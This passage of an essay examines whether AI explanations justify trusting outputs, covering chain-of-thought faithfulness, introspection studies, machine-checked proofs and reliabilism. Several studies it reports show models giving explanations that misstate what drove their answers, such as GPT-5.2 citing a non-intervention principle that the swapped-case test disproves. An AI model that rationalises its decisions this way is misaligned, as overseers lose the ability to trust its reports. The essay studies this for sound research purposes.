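Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be bad, and the pair suggests that something other than the rivers' lengths favoured "yes". Reasoning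 models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### What explanations reveal about a model's other answers

Hint tests measure what explanations omit. Mayne and colleagues measured how much an observer can learn from them. In their experiment, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, and has to predict what the first model will decide. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and A₁ is the share with them, the score is

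(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of its 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from data on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The chains of thought led to the same conclusions. *Monitoring Monitorability* similarly found that reading a model's reasoning reveals more about its behaviour than watching only its actions. It also found that longer reasoning usually reveals more, unlike what Chen and colleagues saw with hints.

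An explanation might help just because it is a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The GPT-5 family's score, for example, fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. So roughly nine-tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself.

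The remaining tenth is still evidence that models have information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks. Some of it may come from the chain of thought, which only the model can use when writing its explanation. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one before answering, also had a small advantage.

These are averages, and some explanations made prediction worse. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The pedestrians' sex made the difference, so the principle can't have decided the first case.

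Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, and most useful for diabetes, with 42.8%. Models didn't seem to be mainly concealing prejudice. When they predicted people's incomes, their explanations were no more likely to mislead if the two people differed in race or sex, but were more likely to if they differed in education or occupation. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the facts that matter most to the task. A physician who asks how much the edge counted may therefore still be misled.

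### Whether models can observe their own workings

A model can describe itself correctly without observing its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to. Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. The model must also have represented being in that state before putting this into words.

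Lindsey's experiments created the internal state by adding a concept's pattern of activity to a model's normal activity. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises the results. Models sometimes reported that something unusual had happened, and occasionally named the concept. In 100 trials without an added concept, the production models never falsely reported one. But the models may only have detected that something was abnormal, since they can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a manipulated prompt.

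*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal state without changing the visible text, and examined only the first token of the model's reply. The model had therefore not yet written anything from which it could infer the change, but its replies still depended on the change.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tried something similar with an internal state associated with pain and got a largely negative result. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it at the point where the answer formed and train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked the model while the state was present, it reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An internal state can evidently affect what a model does without affecting what it reports. *Agentic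 Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes mixed evidence on whether models have access to their own states. It cites a study by Song and colleagues in which models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

A model's reports of how it weighs facts in a decision are closer to what the physician wants. Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to make choices by giving particular weights to the options' attributes, then asked them how heavily they weighted each one. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that, for two models, the stated weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The experimenters had picked the weights at random, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense, and models without the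 training guessed them with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The models made their choices and reports in separate conversations, so they couldn't work out the weights by rereading their choices.

Further training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the experimenters hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. That is roughly as accurate as the people in Morris and colleagues' studies, though the tasks differed.

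*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises an objection that the experimenters accept. Training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences along with the preferences, and the model may recall that fact when asked, without observing how it makes any particular decision. The physician's model might likewise have learned, correctly, that it usually gives great weight to irregular edges, and write this whenever someone asks about a biopsy. It would write the same thing about her patient even if the network had responded to a metal marker on this X-ray.

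## When an explanation is a reason to believe the output

The physician may never learn whether the line about the irregular edge describes what her system responded to. The explanation can still change what she is justified in believing. It can contain an argument she can check herself, or it can be a sign that the system is reliable on cases like this one. It can also expose a defeater, such as a metal marker that the system mistook for disease, in which case she should stop relying on the output. A checkable argument is just as good if it has nothing to do with how the system reached its output. An explanation that serves as a sign of reliability or exposes a defeater usually has to describe accurately how the system reached its output.

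### Arguments the user can check

Suppose a program outputs that 8,633 is not a prime number and explains that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Anyone can do the multiplication and confirm that the output is correct. The program might in fact call every number ending in 3 "not prime" and look for factors afterwards. That would be a bad method, since it gets 13 wrong, and the explanation would be a pure rationalisation, but the multiplication would still prove that 8,633 is not prime.

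In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) says a listener has direct argumentative justification for a conclusion when she is justified in believing the argument's premises and in believing that they strongly support the conclusion. The speaker only has to bring the argument to her attention.

The physician can get some justification of this kind by looking for the irregular edge on the X-ray herself. But then her belief is justified only as far as the edge supports it. The accuracy the system gets from patterns she can't see adds no support, because her argument is only about the edge.

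Unlike the factorisation, her argument can also be weakened by evidence it leaves out. Once someone knows that 8,633 is 89 × 97, nothing the program left out could make it prime. But an irregular edge only makes cancer more likely, and other features of the same shadow may make it less likely. A tool that looks for support for whatever the system concluded will probably find some in most shadows. So the physician should find out whether anyone looked for evidence against the output, or look for some herself, even though the argument needn't describe how the system reached that output.

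### A machine-checked proof

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. People have often believed bad arguments for it. Anthropic recounts that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to repair it.

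Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, where the author has to spell out every step. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof consists of 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement to prove.

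Readers don't have to trust the agents' account of how they produced the proof, because the proof would be just as good if that account were invented. Anthropic published excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, which are interesting as a record of the work, but it didn't verify the mathematics in them, and some of it is wrong. For example, on the last evening one agent discovered that it had approved a false lemma because it had cancelled a term where cancelling isn't valid.

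While the agents worked, their platform tested each proof separately and assumed that the other theorems it relied on were true. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems elsewhere and then built them as a single project. This build would have failed if the final theorem depended on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An outside tool confirmed that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a reference file, and ran the entire proof through Lean's core checker again. A second checker, written independently in another programming language, also accepted the proof.

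Few readers will get direct justification in Goldman's sense from this, since nobody is going to read 13 million lines. Someone who believes the theorem because Lean accepted the proof is relying on Lean. That is much better than relying on Claude, because Lean's core is a fairly small program that only applies fixed rules, but people have to know how to read Lean's result.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated the risk with a bogus proof only a few lines long. The security company had found a fault in how Lean extracts pieces of text. When the requested piece is one character at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled code gives the whole original. Together, these results prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. Lean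 marked the bogus proof with its usual blue check marks. The fault was outside the core checker, and a user who listed the proof's axioms would have seen, besides the three standard ones, a fourth that amounts to trusting the compiled code. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, so it can't depend on this fault.

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. It can therefore prove that two different natural numbers have a difference of 0. The proof is correct, but a reader who took the minus sign to mean ordinary subtraction would think Lean had proved something absurd.

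This is unlikely to happen with Fermat's Last Theorem itself, which takes one line to state and which the team matched to the version in Lean's main library of mathematics. The intermediate results are riskier. Several are named after famous theorems, such as Ribet's and Mazur's, but are only the restricted versions that this argument needs. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems. People still do most of the work of checking what statements mean. On Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean's users, someone asked the builders of another AI-assisted proof how they made sure that their formal statements matched the intended mathematics. One of them answered that they had checked the critical statements by hand.

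A reader of the Fermat proof also learns very little about why the theorem is true. Anthropic released the files without comments and says in its documentation that nobody has refereed them as mathematics. The company wrote in its announcement that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can understand. The proof gives the strongest possible grounds for believing the theorem, but it explains almost as little to a mathematician as a printout of a network's weights would explain about the network's output.

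### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

People can also check some claims about the past by reproducing a result. In 2000 the US government published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. A public procedure generates each curve from a 20-byte number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, and some people suspected that it had picked them to produce curves it could break.

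The accepted story came from human memory. According to *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), Jerry Solinas of the NSA was supposed to have made the seeds in 1997 by scrambling some English sentences that he later forgot. A recollection in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) suggests the text was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateurs investigated, and in 2023 Valsorda, a cryptographer, announced a bounty for the answer.

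The story was wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found the real source of the seeds, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The generator produces one byte at a time. The procedure tries each sequence of 20 bytes as a seed and rejects it if the resulting curve isn't valid. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and confirmed that it produces the published seeds.

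His check would be just as convincing if Claude had guessed the answer. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, and two years contain only about 63 million seconds. Even if a program tried a million candidates for each of those seconds, the chance that any would match a particular seed by coincidence would be less than 1 in 10³⁴. Nobody could test the recollection about a joke sentence by running a program, so people could judge it only by how likely the memory was to be accurate.

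The explanation is still partial. Valsorda found that the procedure must have included two rules that aren't in the official standard. One is fairly clear, but nobody has worked out the other, and without it the program produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA supplied.

Knowing where the seeds came from also doesn't quite establish that the curves are safe. Someone who wanted a weak curve could have tried many starting times and kept one that produced it, and rerunning the program can't rule this out. But there were only tens of millions of seconds to choose from, so this would work only if curves with some secret weakness were fairly common. The result therefore makes deliberate sabotage much less plausible but doesn't exclude it. Anthropic notes that most researchers already trusted the curves.

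### Listeners who can't check the argument

The physician's patient is in a worse position than she is. He can look at the X-ray, but he doesn't know what an irregular edge means. Goldman is mainly interested in novices like him who hear two experts disagree and have to decide which to believe.

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and a novice can't tell whether it is true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. For a patient, "You had an X-ray here six years ago" is exoteric, while "A cancer would have grown in that time" is esoteric. The important steps in an expert's argument are usually esoteric, and even a novice who accepts them may not be able to judge how strongly they support the conclusion.

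The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a lay person's trust in an expert has to be blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have his own reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. These can come from how the expert argues. Suppose the radiologist tells the patient that the irregular edge suggests cancer. The physician answers that old scars can look like that too, and that this shadow hasn't changed in six years. The radiologist has no reply, but the physician answers every other point he raises. The patient can't assess the medicine, but he can notice which of them has answers. The best explanation may be that the physician knows more, which would make her conclusion more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification.

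Goldman cautions that quick, smooth answers aren't conclusive evidence of expertise. They might suggest that someone has thought about the objections before, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one, as in court cases.

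A patient who can't assess an answer may not be able to tell a real one from a confident change of subject. Questioning works to the extent that people who don't know a subject tend to run out of things to say. Language models rarely do. Two of the medical explanations that Lindsey and colleagues got from Claude read equally well, although only one had good evidence behind it. A fluent defence from a chatbot is therefore a much weaker sign of knowledge than the same defence from a doctor.

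It also matters whether the one defending a diagnosis is the one who made it. The radiologist who answers the physician's objections read the X-ray himself, so his answers are evidence about his competence at the task. If one network reads the image and a separate language model explains the result, a good defence shows that the language model has some medical knowledge, but the patient learns almost nothing from it about the network that made the diagnosis.

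Arguments are only one of five kinds of evidence on Goldman's list. A novice can also consider how many other experts agree, what qualified people and institutions think of each expert, whether either expert has an interest in the answer, and how often each has been right before. An explanation of a single decision provides none of this evidence. Agreement can mislead, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add little evidence that the guru is right, because they would have agreed with him either way.

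### Signs of reliability and defeaters

When a listener can't check a claim, its source matters a great deal. Goldman imagines a stranger who states an advanced mathematical proposition to a passer-by. Whether the passer-by should believe it depends on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. If the claim were that 89 × 97 = 8,633, the source would make no difference, because the passer-by could check the multiplication.

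An explanation can give the physician evidence about the network's reliability. If the network responded to the shadow's irregular edge, it was using a genuine sign of disease on this X-ray, and she has more reason to rely on it here than its average accuracy would give her. If the explanation is wrong about what the network responded to, she has learned nothing about its reliability, although the edge itself may still be evidence of disease.

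Peters argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that post hoc explanations can be a reason to believe an output. Peters gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked to justify the diagnosis, she points out the protein deposits in one region and mentions her training on thousands of scans and the high accuracy of her earlier diagnoses. Peters argues that these are strong reasons even though nobody can observe what went on in her mind, and that an opaque model with an explanation tool could offer reasons of the same sort.

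The comparison is fair, but the neuroradiologist's three reasons support her diagnosis in different ways. A colleague can look at the deposits, so they support the diagnosis however she arrived at it. Her training and her record support it without explaining it. None of the three depends on her having an accurate view of her own thinking, but when an explanation tool claims to show what a model used, we have to ask whether it does so accurately. Peters accepts that developers have to test this, for example by masking the highlighted features to see whether the model's performance falls, by producing altered cases, or by checking whether several explanation methods agree. Of these, only masking and altering test the model itself.

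The same need for accuracy applies to most defeaters. In another of Goldman's examples, someone sitting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a person nearby describing the passing traffic, and reasonably believes the descriptions. Then the listener looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing the other way. This defeats the listener's justification for believing the descriptions, and an explanation revealing that the system responded to a metal marker defeats the physician's justification in the same way.

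A partial explanation can be enough to undermine an output. If the marker pushed the score over the threshold, it hardly matters what else the tool omitted. Supporting the output takes more, because the tool might accurately name the edge, which contributed a little, and omit the marker, which contributed most. So a short list of accurate factors is often better at undermining an output than at supporting it. But an inaccurate list can wrongly undermine or support an output. If the tool wrongly names the marker, the physician may dismiss a correct diagnosis, and this would be reasonable until she learned of the tool's error.

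An explanation can give a reason to doubt the output even if it doesn't describe the process that produced it. If the text mentions an irregular edge but the physician can see that the edge is smooth, the text's argument for the diagnosis fails. If the same system wrote the text and made the diagnosis, she should also wonder what else it got wrong about the image. If a separate tool wrote the text, the diagnostic system may not have made that mistake.

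### How much an explanation should change belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the chance that the output is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a correct output before the physician reads the explanation, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how often an explanation like this one appears when the output is correct, divided by how often it appears when the output is wrong.

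Suppose the system is right in 80% of cases like this one, so the prior odds that it is right are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Suppose also that the physician finds its explanation convincing in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases where it is wrong. The likelihood ratio of a convincing explanation is then 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and the posterior odds are 4 × 1.125 = 4.5. A convincing explanation should therefore raise her confidence only from 80% to 4.5/5.5, or about 82%.

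Now suppose a different tool also convinces her in 90% of the right cases, but in only 20% of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, the posterior odds are 18, and her belief should rise to about 95%. The counts for 1,000 recommendations by the same system show where the difference comes from:

| | Tool that convinces in 80% of wrong cases | Tool that convinces in 20% of wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
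| Right output, convincing explanation | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong output, convincing explanation | 160 | 40 |
| Belief after a convincing explanation | 82% | 95% |
| Right output, unconvincing explanation | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong output, unconvincing explanation | 40 | 160 |
| Belief after an unconvincing explanation | 67% | 33% |

The tools are equally convincing when the system is right, so a developer who collected physicians' opinions only on explanations of correct diagnoses would find no difference between the tools. The better tool is better because it more often fails to convince when the system is wrong. When its explanation fails to convince the physician, she should think the output more likely wrong than right. A tool that made every output sound sensible would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so its explanations would give her no evidence about whether the output was right.

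These percentages are invented, but a hospital could estimate real ones by showing physicians the system's explanations for past patients whose biopsy results are known. The cases would have to include many of the system's mistakes.

How often a tool convinces people of wrong outputs depends partly on how they judge its explanations. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people judge a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn themselves. In the experiment, participants guessed which of two labels an image classifier had chosen for a photograph, either with or without a saliency map. Other participants marked the parts of the photograph they thought important for each label. To predict the guesses of people who saw a map, the theory combines the guesses of people who didn't with a measure of how closely the classifier's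 map resembles the other participants' markings for each label. Across the 89 photographs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual guesses.

The participants were asked to guess what the classifier had answered, not whether it was right. But if the physician judges explanations the same way, a patch over the shadow will convince her because that is where she would have put it. The maps that Adebayo and colleagues found to be virtually the same for a trained and an untrained network could easily pass that test. They would convince her about equally often whether the system was right or wrong.

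An explanation with a high likelihood ratio doesn't make the system more accurate. In the example, the system makes the same 200 mistakes with either tool. But if the physician accepts the cases with convincing explanations and sends the others to a colleague who is always right, the better tool cuts the mistakes that reach patients from 200 to 40, though it requires 240 second readings. With the worse tool, 160 mistakes would reach patients.

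In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi argue that an explanation properly contributes to trust only if it justifies the belief that something is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor it less. They doubt that explanations do this for a physician's trust in an AI system, but think they may do it for the public's trust in a physician who uses the system. Patients could then trust the system's advice partly because they trust physicians not to believe it completely.

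### What an ideal reasoner would gain

The physician must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she had already noticed the edge and allowed for it in her prior odds, a line of text about the edge gives her no new evidence. More generally, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from a model's input and prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both.

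The proof makes three assumptions:

1. A fixed procedure produces the explanation from the input and the prediction, and uses no other information about the case.
2. The reasoner sees the input and the prediction.
3. She knows how probable every combination of input, prediction and true state is, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and always chooses the action with the highest expected value.

Guo and colleagues then apply a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If someone can produce a second piece of information from a first without knowing the true state of the world, the second can't be worth more than the first for any decision. A reasoner with the X-ray and the prediction could run the procedure and produce the explanation herself, so adding the explanation doesn't make them worth more. It doesn't make them worth less either, because she could ignore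 it.

Likelihood ratios give the same result. For a given X-ray and prediction, the procedure produces the same explanation whether or not the patient has the disease, so the ratio is 1. This is consistent with the ratios of 1.125 and 4.5 because the physician's 80% was an average over many cases and didn't account for everything in this image.

The third assumption is extremely demanding. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all of the model's input gains nothing from its prediction either, so she would have no use for the AI system. She would also know the factors of 8,633 as soon as she saw the number. Real people don't immediately see everything that follows from what they know, so an explanation can help them even when it contains only information they already have.

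Guo and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Some people perceive the input imperfectly, as when a tired physician overlooks the edge, and the explanation may make the same information easier for them to take in. Others have reasonable beliefs but make poor decisions based on them. Comparing the highlighted features with their own understanding of the case may help them judge whether the prediction is right and how much to rely on it.

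Explanations can also help if the first two assumptions fail. If a tool had access to an X-ray of the patient from six years earlier that the physician hadn't seen, its explanation could give her information that even an ideal reasoner in her place would want.

To estimate how much there is to gain, Guo and colleagues worked through a biopsy decision with hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient had the disease and 0 if not. Skipping the biopsy scored 0.5 either way, a value they chose for demonstration, so a biopsy was worthwhile whenever the chance of disease was above 50%. An ideal reasoner who used the patients' data scored about 0.12 (roughly 25%) higher than one who knew only how common the disease was.

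The 0.12 is the most that anyone could gain from the patients' data, whether or not an explanation helped them to use it. Guo and colleagues also calculated what an ideal reasoner could achieve with the explanations alone. Examples of similar patients were worth more than LIME or SHAP, but all of them were worth much less than 0.12. So most of any benefit would have to come from explanations helping people to read the data itself.

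No physicians took part, so the figures show only potential. The researchers inferred the disease, heart dysfunction, from blood tests and simulated doctors' decisions by applying rules to radiologists' written reports. The explanations on their own added little to those simulated decisions.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that mattered to a model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 for highlighting random words. The difference is within the margin of error, so a large part of the improvement may not have depended on which words the tool highlighted.

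Fok and Weld argued that explanations improve decisions only if they let users verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, and the three ways of supporting a belief suggest they are right. For example, a notice that the system often fails on images from portable scanners doesn't verify anything about this patient's lung, but it could rightly lead the physician to give more weight to her own reading.

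The notice helps her because she has her own reading of the X-ray. Guo and colleagues point out that someone who has no idea how the X-ray or the system's predictions relate to disease can't judge a coloured patch or a remark about an edge. An explanation could help such a person only by stating how likely the prediction is to be right.

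## Whether a good track record is enough without an explanation

Suppose the physician's screen shows only the recommendation and a test result, without a coloured patch or a line of text. The test found that the system was right 90% of the time in past patients with a shadow on the lung. Holm distinguishes two views about whether she may use such an output. On the Validation View, she may use it as long as the system meets medicine's safety and reliability standards for drugs and devices. On the Explanation View, she may use it only if she also gets a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it.

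The two views conflict, but both could be false. Someone might think that the physician doesn't need an explanation but that the usual tests don't give her enough information.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) defends a position close to the Validation View by comparing AI systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to prescribe both, because patients got better. London adds that doctors who relied on theories about why a treatment should work have sometimes harmed their patients. If hospitals chose less accurate systems because they were easier to explain, some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed.

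Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to comparing diagnostic systems with drugs. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped patients with similar symptoms in trials. A diagnostic system, however, takes over part of the deciding, for which doctors can normally give reasons. But a physician could give the same kind of reason for ordering a biopsy, namely that the system flagged a shadow and is right about 90% of such shadows. This reason wouldn't help a colleague who wanted to check the diagnosis itself.

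The comparison between drugs and diagnostic systems is weaker in how they are tested. A drug trial typically assigns patients at random to the drug or a placebo and measures what happens to them. Developers often test a diagnostic system by counting its correct answers on stored images. That shows whether the system can read X-rays, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

Babic and colleagues make a related point about trust in paracetamol. Scientists still don't fully understand how the drug relieves pain, but people trust it because of the trials and the agencies that approve drugs. People would stop trusting an approved drug if they came to believe that the agency didn't care about safety.

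Understanding can even reduce trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except for one rule, which lowers the chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone could understand this algorithm completely, and would trust it less as a result. Understanding is therefore not sufficient for trust, and the paracetamol case suggests that it isn't necessary either.

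The sports-car rule also shows that a track record can miss a defeater. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients drive red sports cars, and that half of all patients would normally get an organ. The rule would reduce the expected number of transplants among those 20 from 10 to 9, which nobody would notice in the results. Someone who read the rules would find the defeater at once.

### Computational reliabilism

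The Validation View fits well with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply a version called computational reliabilism to medicine. In their example, a black box called dose-AI calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because a reliable algorithm calculated it. Durán and Jongsma don't try to make the algorithm less opaque. They look for outside signs that it is reliable, and take four from earlier work on computer simulations:

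- Verification and validation. Verification compares the system's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification in it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, covering how earlier systems were designed, coded and run.
- Expert knowledge, meaning the judgements of the specialists who evaluate and approve the system.

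In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) sorts a longer list of indicators into three types: the algorithm's technical performance, its fit with established scientific concepts and theories, and its acceptance after debate, testing and replication. No single indicator is decisive, and how much each one matters depends on the context.

This theory therefore requires more than a good score. Durán discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the score still doesn't justify believing that a man is a criminal because of his face. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social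 conditions, and the network had no connection to any accepted knowledge about these.

Durán is right that the belief isn't justified, but the reason may simply be that the network's good record doesn't extend to people in general. Durán also wonders whether the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If it did, its output would be some evidence even though nobody understood the connection, just as pain relief was evidence that aspirin worked. On this view, knowledge about crime matters mainly because it gives people a strong reason to doubt that the score would hold up elsewhere.

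Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools only move the problem from the system to the tool. A physician who sees a heat map needs a reason to believe it shows how the system works, and if that reason has to come from a second tool, she will need a third to check the second. Buijsman replies that this regress stops early because some methods correctly describe part of the system's behaviour. A counterfactual explanation, for example, identifies a change that would alter the output. For less direct methods such as LIME, the physician could rely on tests of how often the tool's explanations match the system. Those tests are also a track record, so anyone who wants explanations from such a tool has to accept track records at some point. Durán and Jongsma suggest adding transparency to their list of indicators.

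Like Holm, they don't think a reliable output settles what to do. If a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection, some physicians would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects.

### Chicken sexers, Norman and Truetemp

Reliabilism is a form of externalism, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer isn't aware of. Internalists think a justified believer must have access to some reason for the belief. The two sides have tested their theories on the same few cases for decades.

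Chicken sexers sort newly hatched chicks into males and females. In the philosophers' version of the story, they are nearly always right but have no idea how they do it. Externalists conclude that they know the sex of each chick because their ability is reliable. Many internalists agree that the sexers know, but credit a reason that the sexers do have, which is that they have been right thousands of times before. On this view, a beginner with the same ability who had never learned her results wouldn't yet be justified. (Real chicken sexers are less mysterious. In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave beginners a short set of instructions about which shapes to look for, and the beginners then sorted photographs about as well as professionals.)

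The philosopher Laurence BonJour removed the track record in 1980 with the case of Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it. BonJour's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Norman's belief comes from a reliable process.
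2. As far as Norman can tell, the belief has nothing to support it, so it is irrational for him to hold it.
3. A belief that is irrational to hold isn't justified.
4. So reliability is not enough for justification.

Some externalists reject the second step and say that Norman is justified, however strange that seems. Goldman, who developed reliabilism, agreed with BonJour that Norman is not justified but denied that this refutes reliabilism. He argued that Norman should have realised he would probably have noticed signs of such a power by now if he had it. Norman is therefore ignoring a defeater, and a reliabilist can require that a believer have none.

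In a 1990 thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp often thinks, for example, that it is 104 degrees, and he is always right, but he has never wondered why or checked a thermometer. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp has accurate information but no knowledge, because he has no idea that the information is accurate. Some externalists say that he does know the temperature, since an implant can be as reliable as an eye. Others say that the process producing the belief has to be one of the believer's own abilities, and that a secret implant isn't one.

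A physician who obeyed an untested system would be much like Norman, even if the system happened to be excellent. But suppose a scientist compares Truetemp's thoughts with a thermometer a thousand times and shows him the results. Truetemp still knows nothing about the implant, but he now has a good reason to believe his thoughts about the temperature, and it is one that most internalists could accept. A physician who has read a system's test results is in the same position. The cases of Norman and Truetemp therefore show at most that a person needs some reason to think a source is reliable, which is much less than the Explanation View requires.

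### Keeping score in forecasting and diagnosis

Hurricane forecasting is close to an ideal case for the Validation View. A model makes its forecast before anyone knows what path the storm will take, and forecasters can check it within days. If a model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts over several seasons, a forecaster would have good reason to rely on it, even if nobody could explain any of its predictions.

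However, many of the forecasts in a season concern the same few storms, so a couple of unusual storms could change the record's average considerably. A good record on storms' paths would also be weak evidence about how well the model predicts their strength.

Developers can score a diagnostic system in a similar way by giving it and a group of physicians the same simulated patients and letting both ask questions and order tests. If the system got more diagnoses right than the physicians, that would be evidence of its skill even if no one could explain its answers.

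If a diagnostic system beat physicians in a test with simulated patients, the strength of that evidence would depend on the cases and the physicians. Hospitals usually send very hard cases to specialists, so a system that beat generalists on those cases might still be worse than the specialists. Real patients may also forget a symptom or refuse a test, and a test with simulated patients can't measure whether the diagnoses improved or harmed anyone's health.

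A hospital that starts using a diagnostic system will also find it harder to check the system's accuracy than a forecaster does to check a storm forecast. The forecaster can see where every storm goes, but the laboratory examines tissue only from patients who have a biopsy. If the system mistakes a cancer for a scar and nobody orders a biopsy, the hospital may not discover the mistake for a year or more. It would learn about false alarms much sooner than about missed cancers.

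### Which cases the figure covers

The physician's 90% is an average over many patients, and her patient belongs to many groups at once. Suppose the developers tested the system on 1,000 shadows. It judged 846 of the 900 on images from a fixed scanner correctly (94%), but only 54 of the 100 on images from a portable one. If a portable scanner took her patient's X-ray, the relevant figure seems to be 54%, only slightly better than chance.

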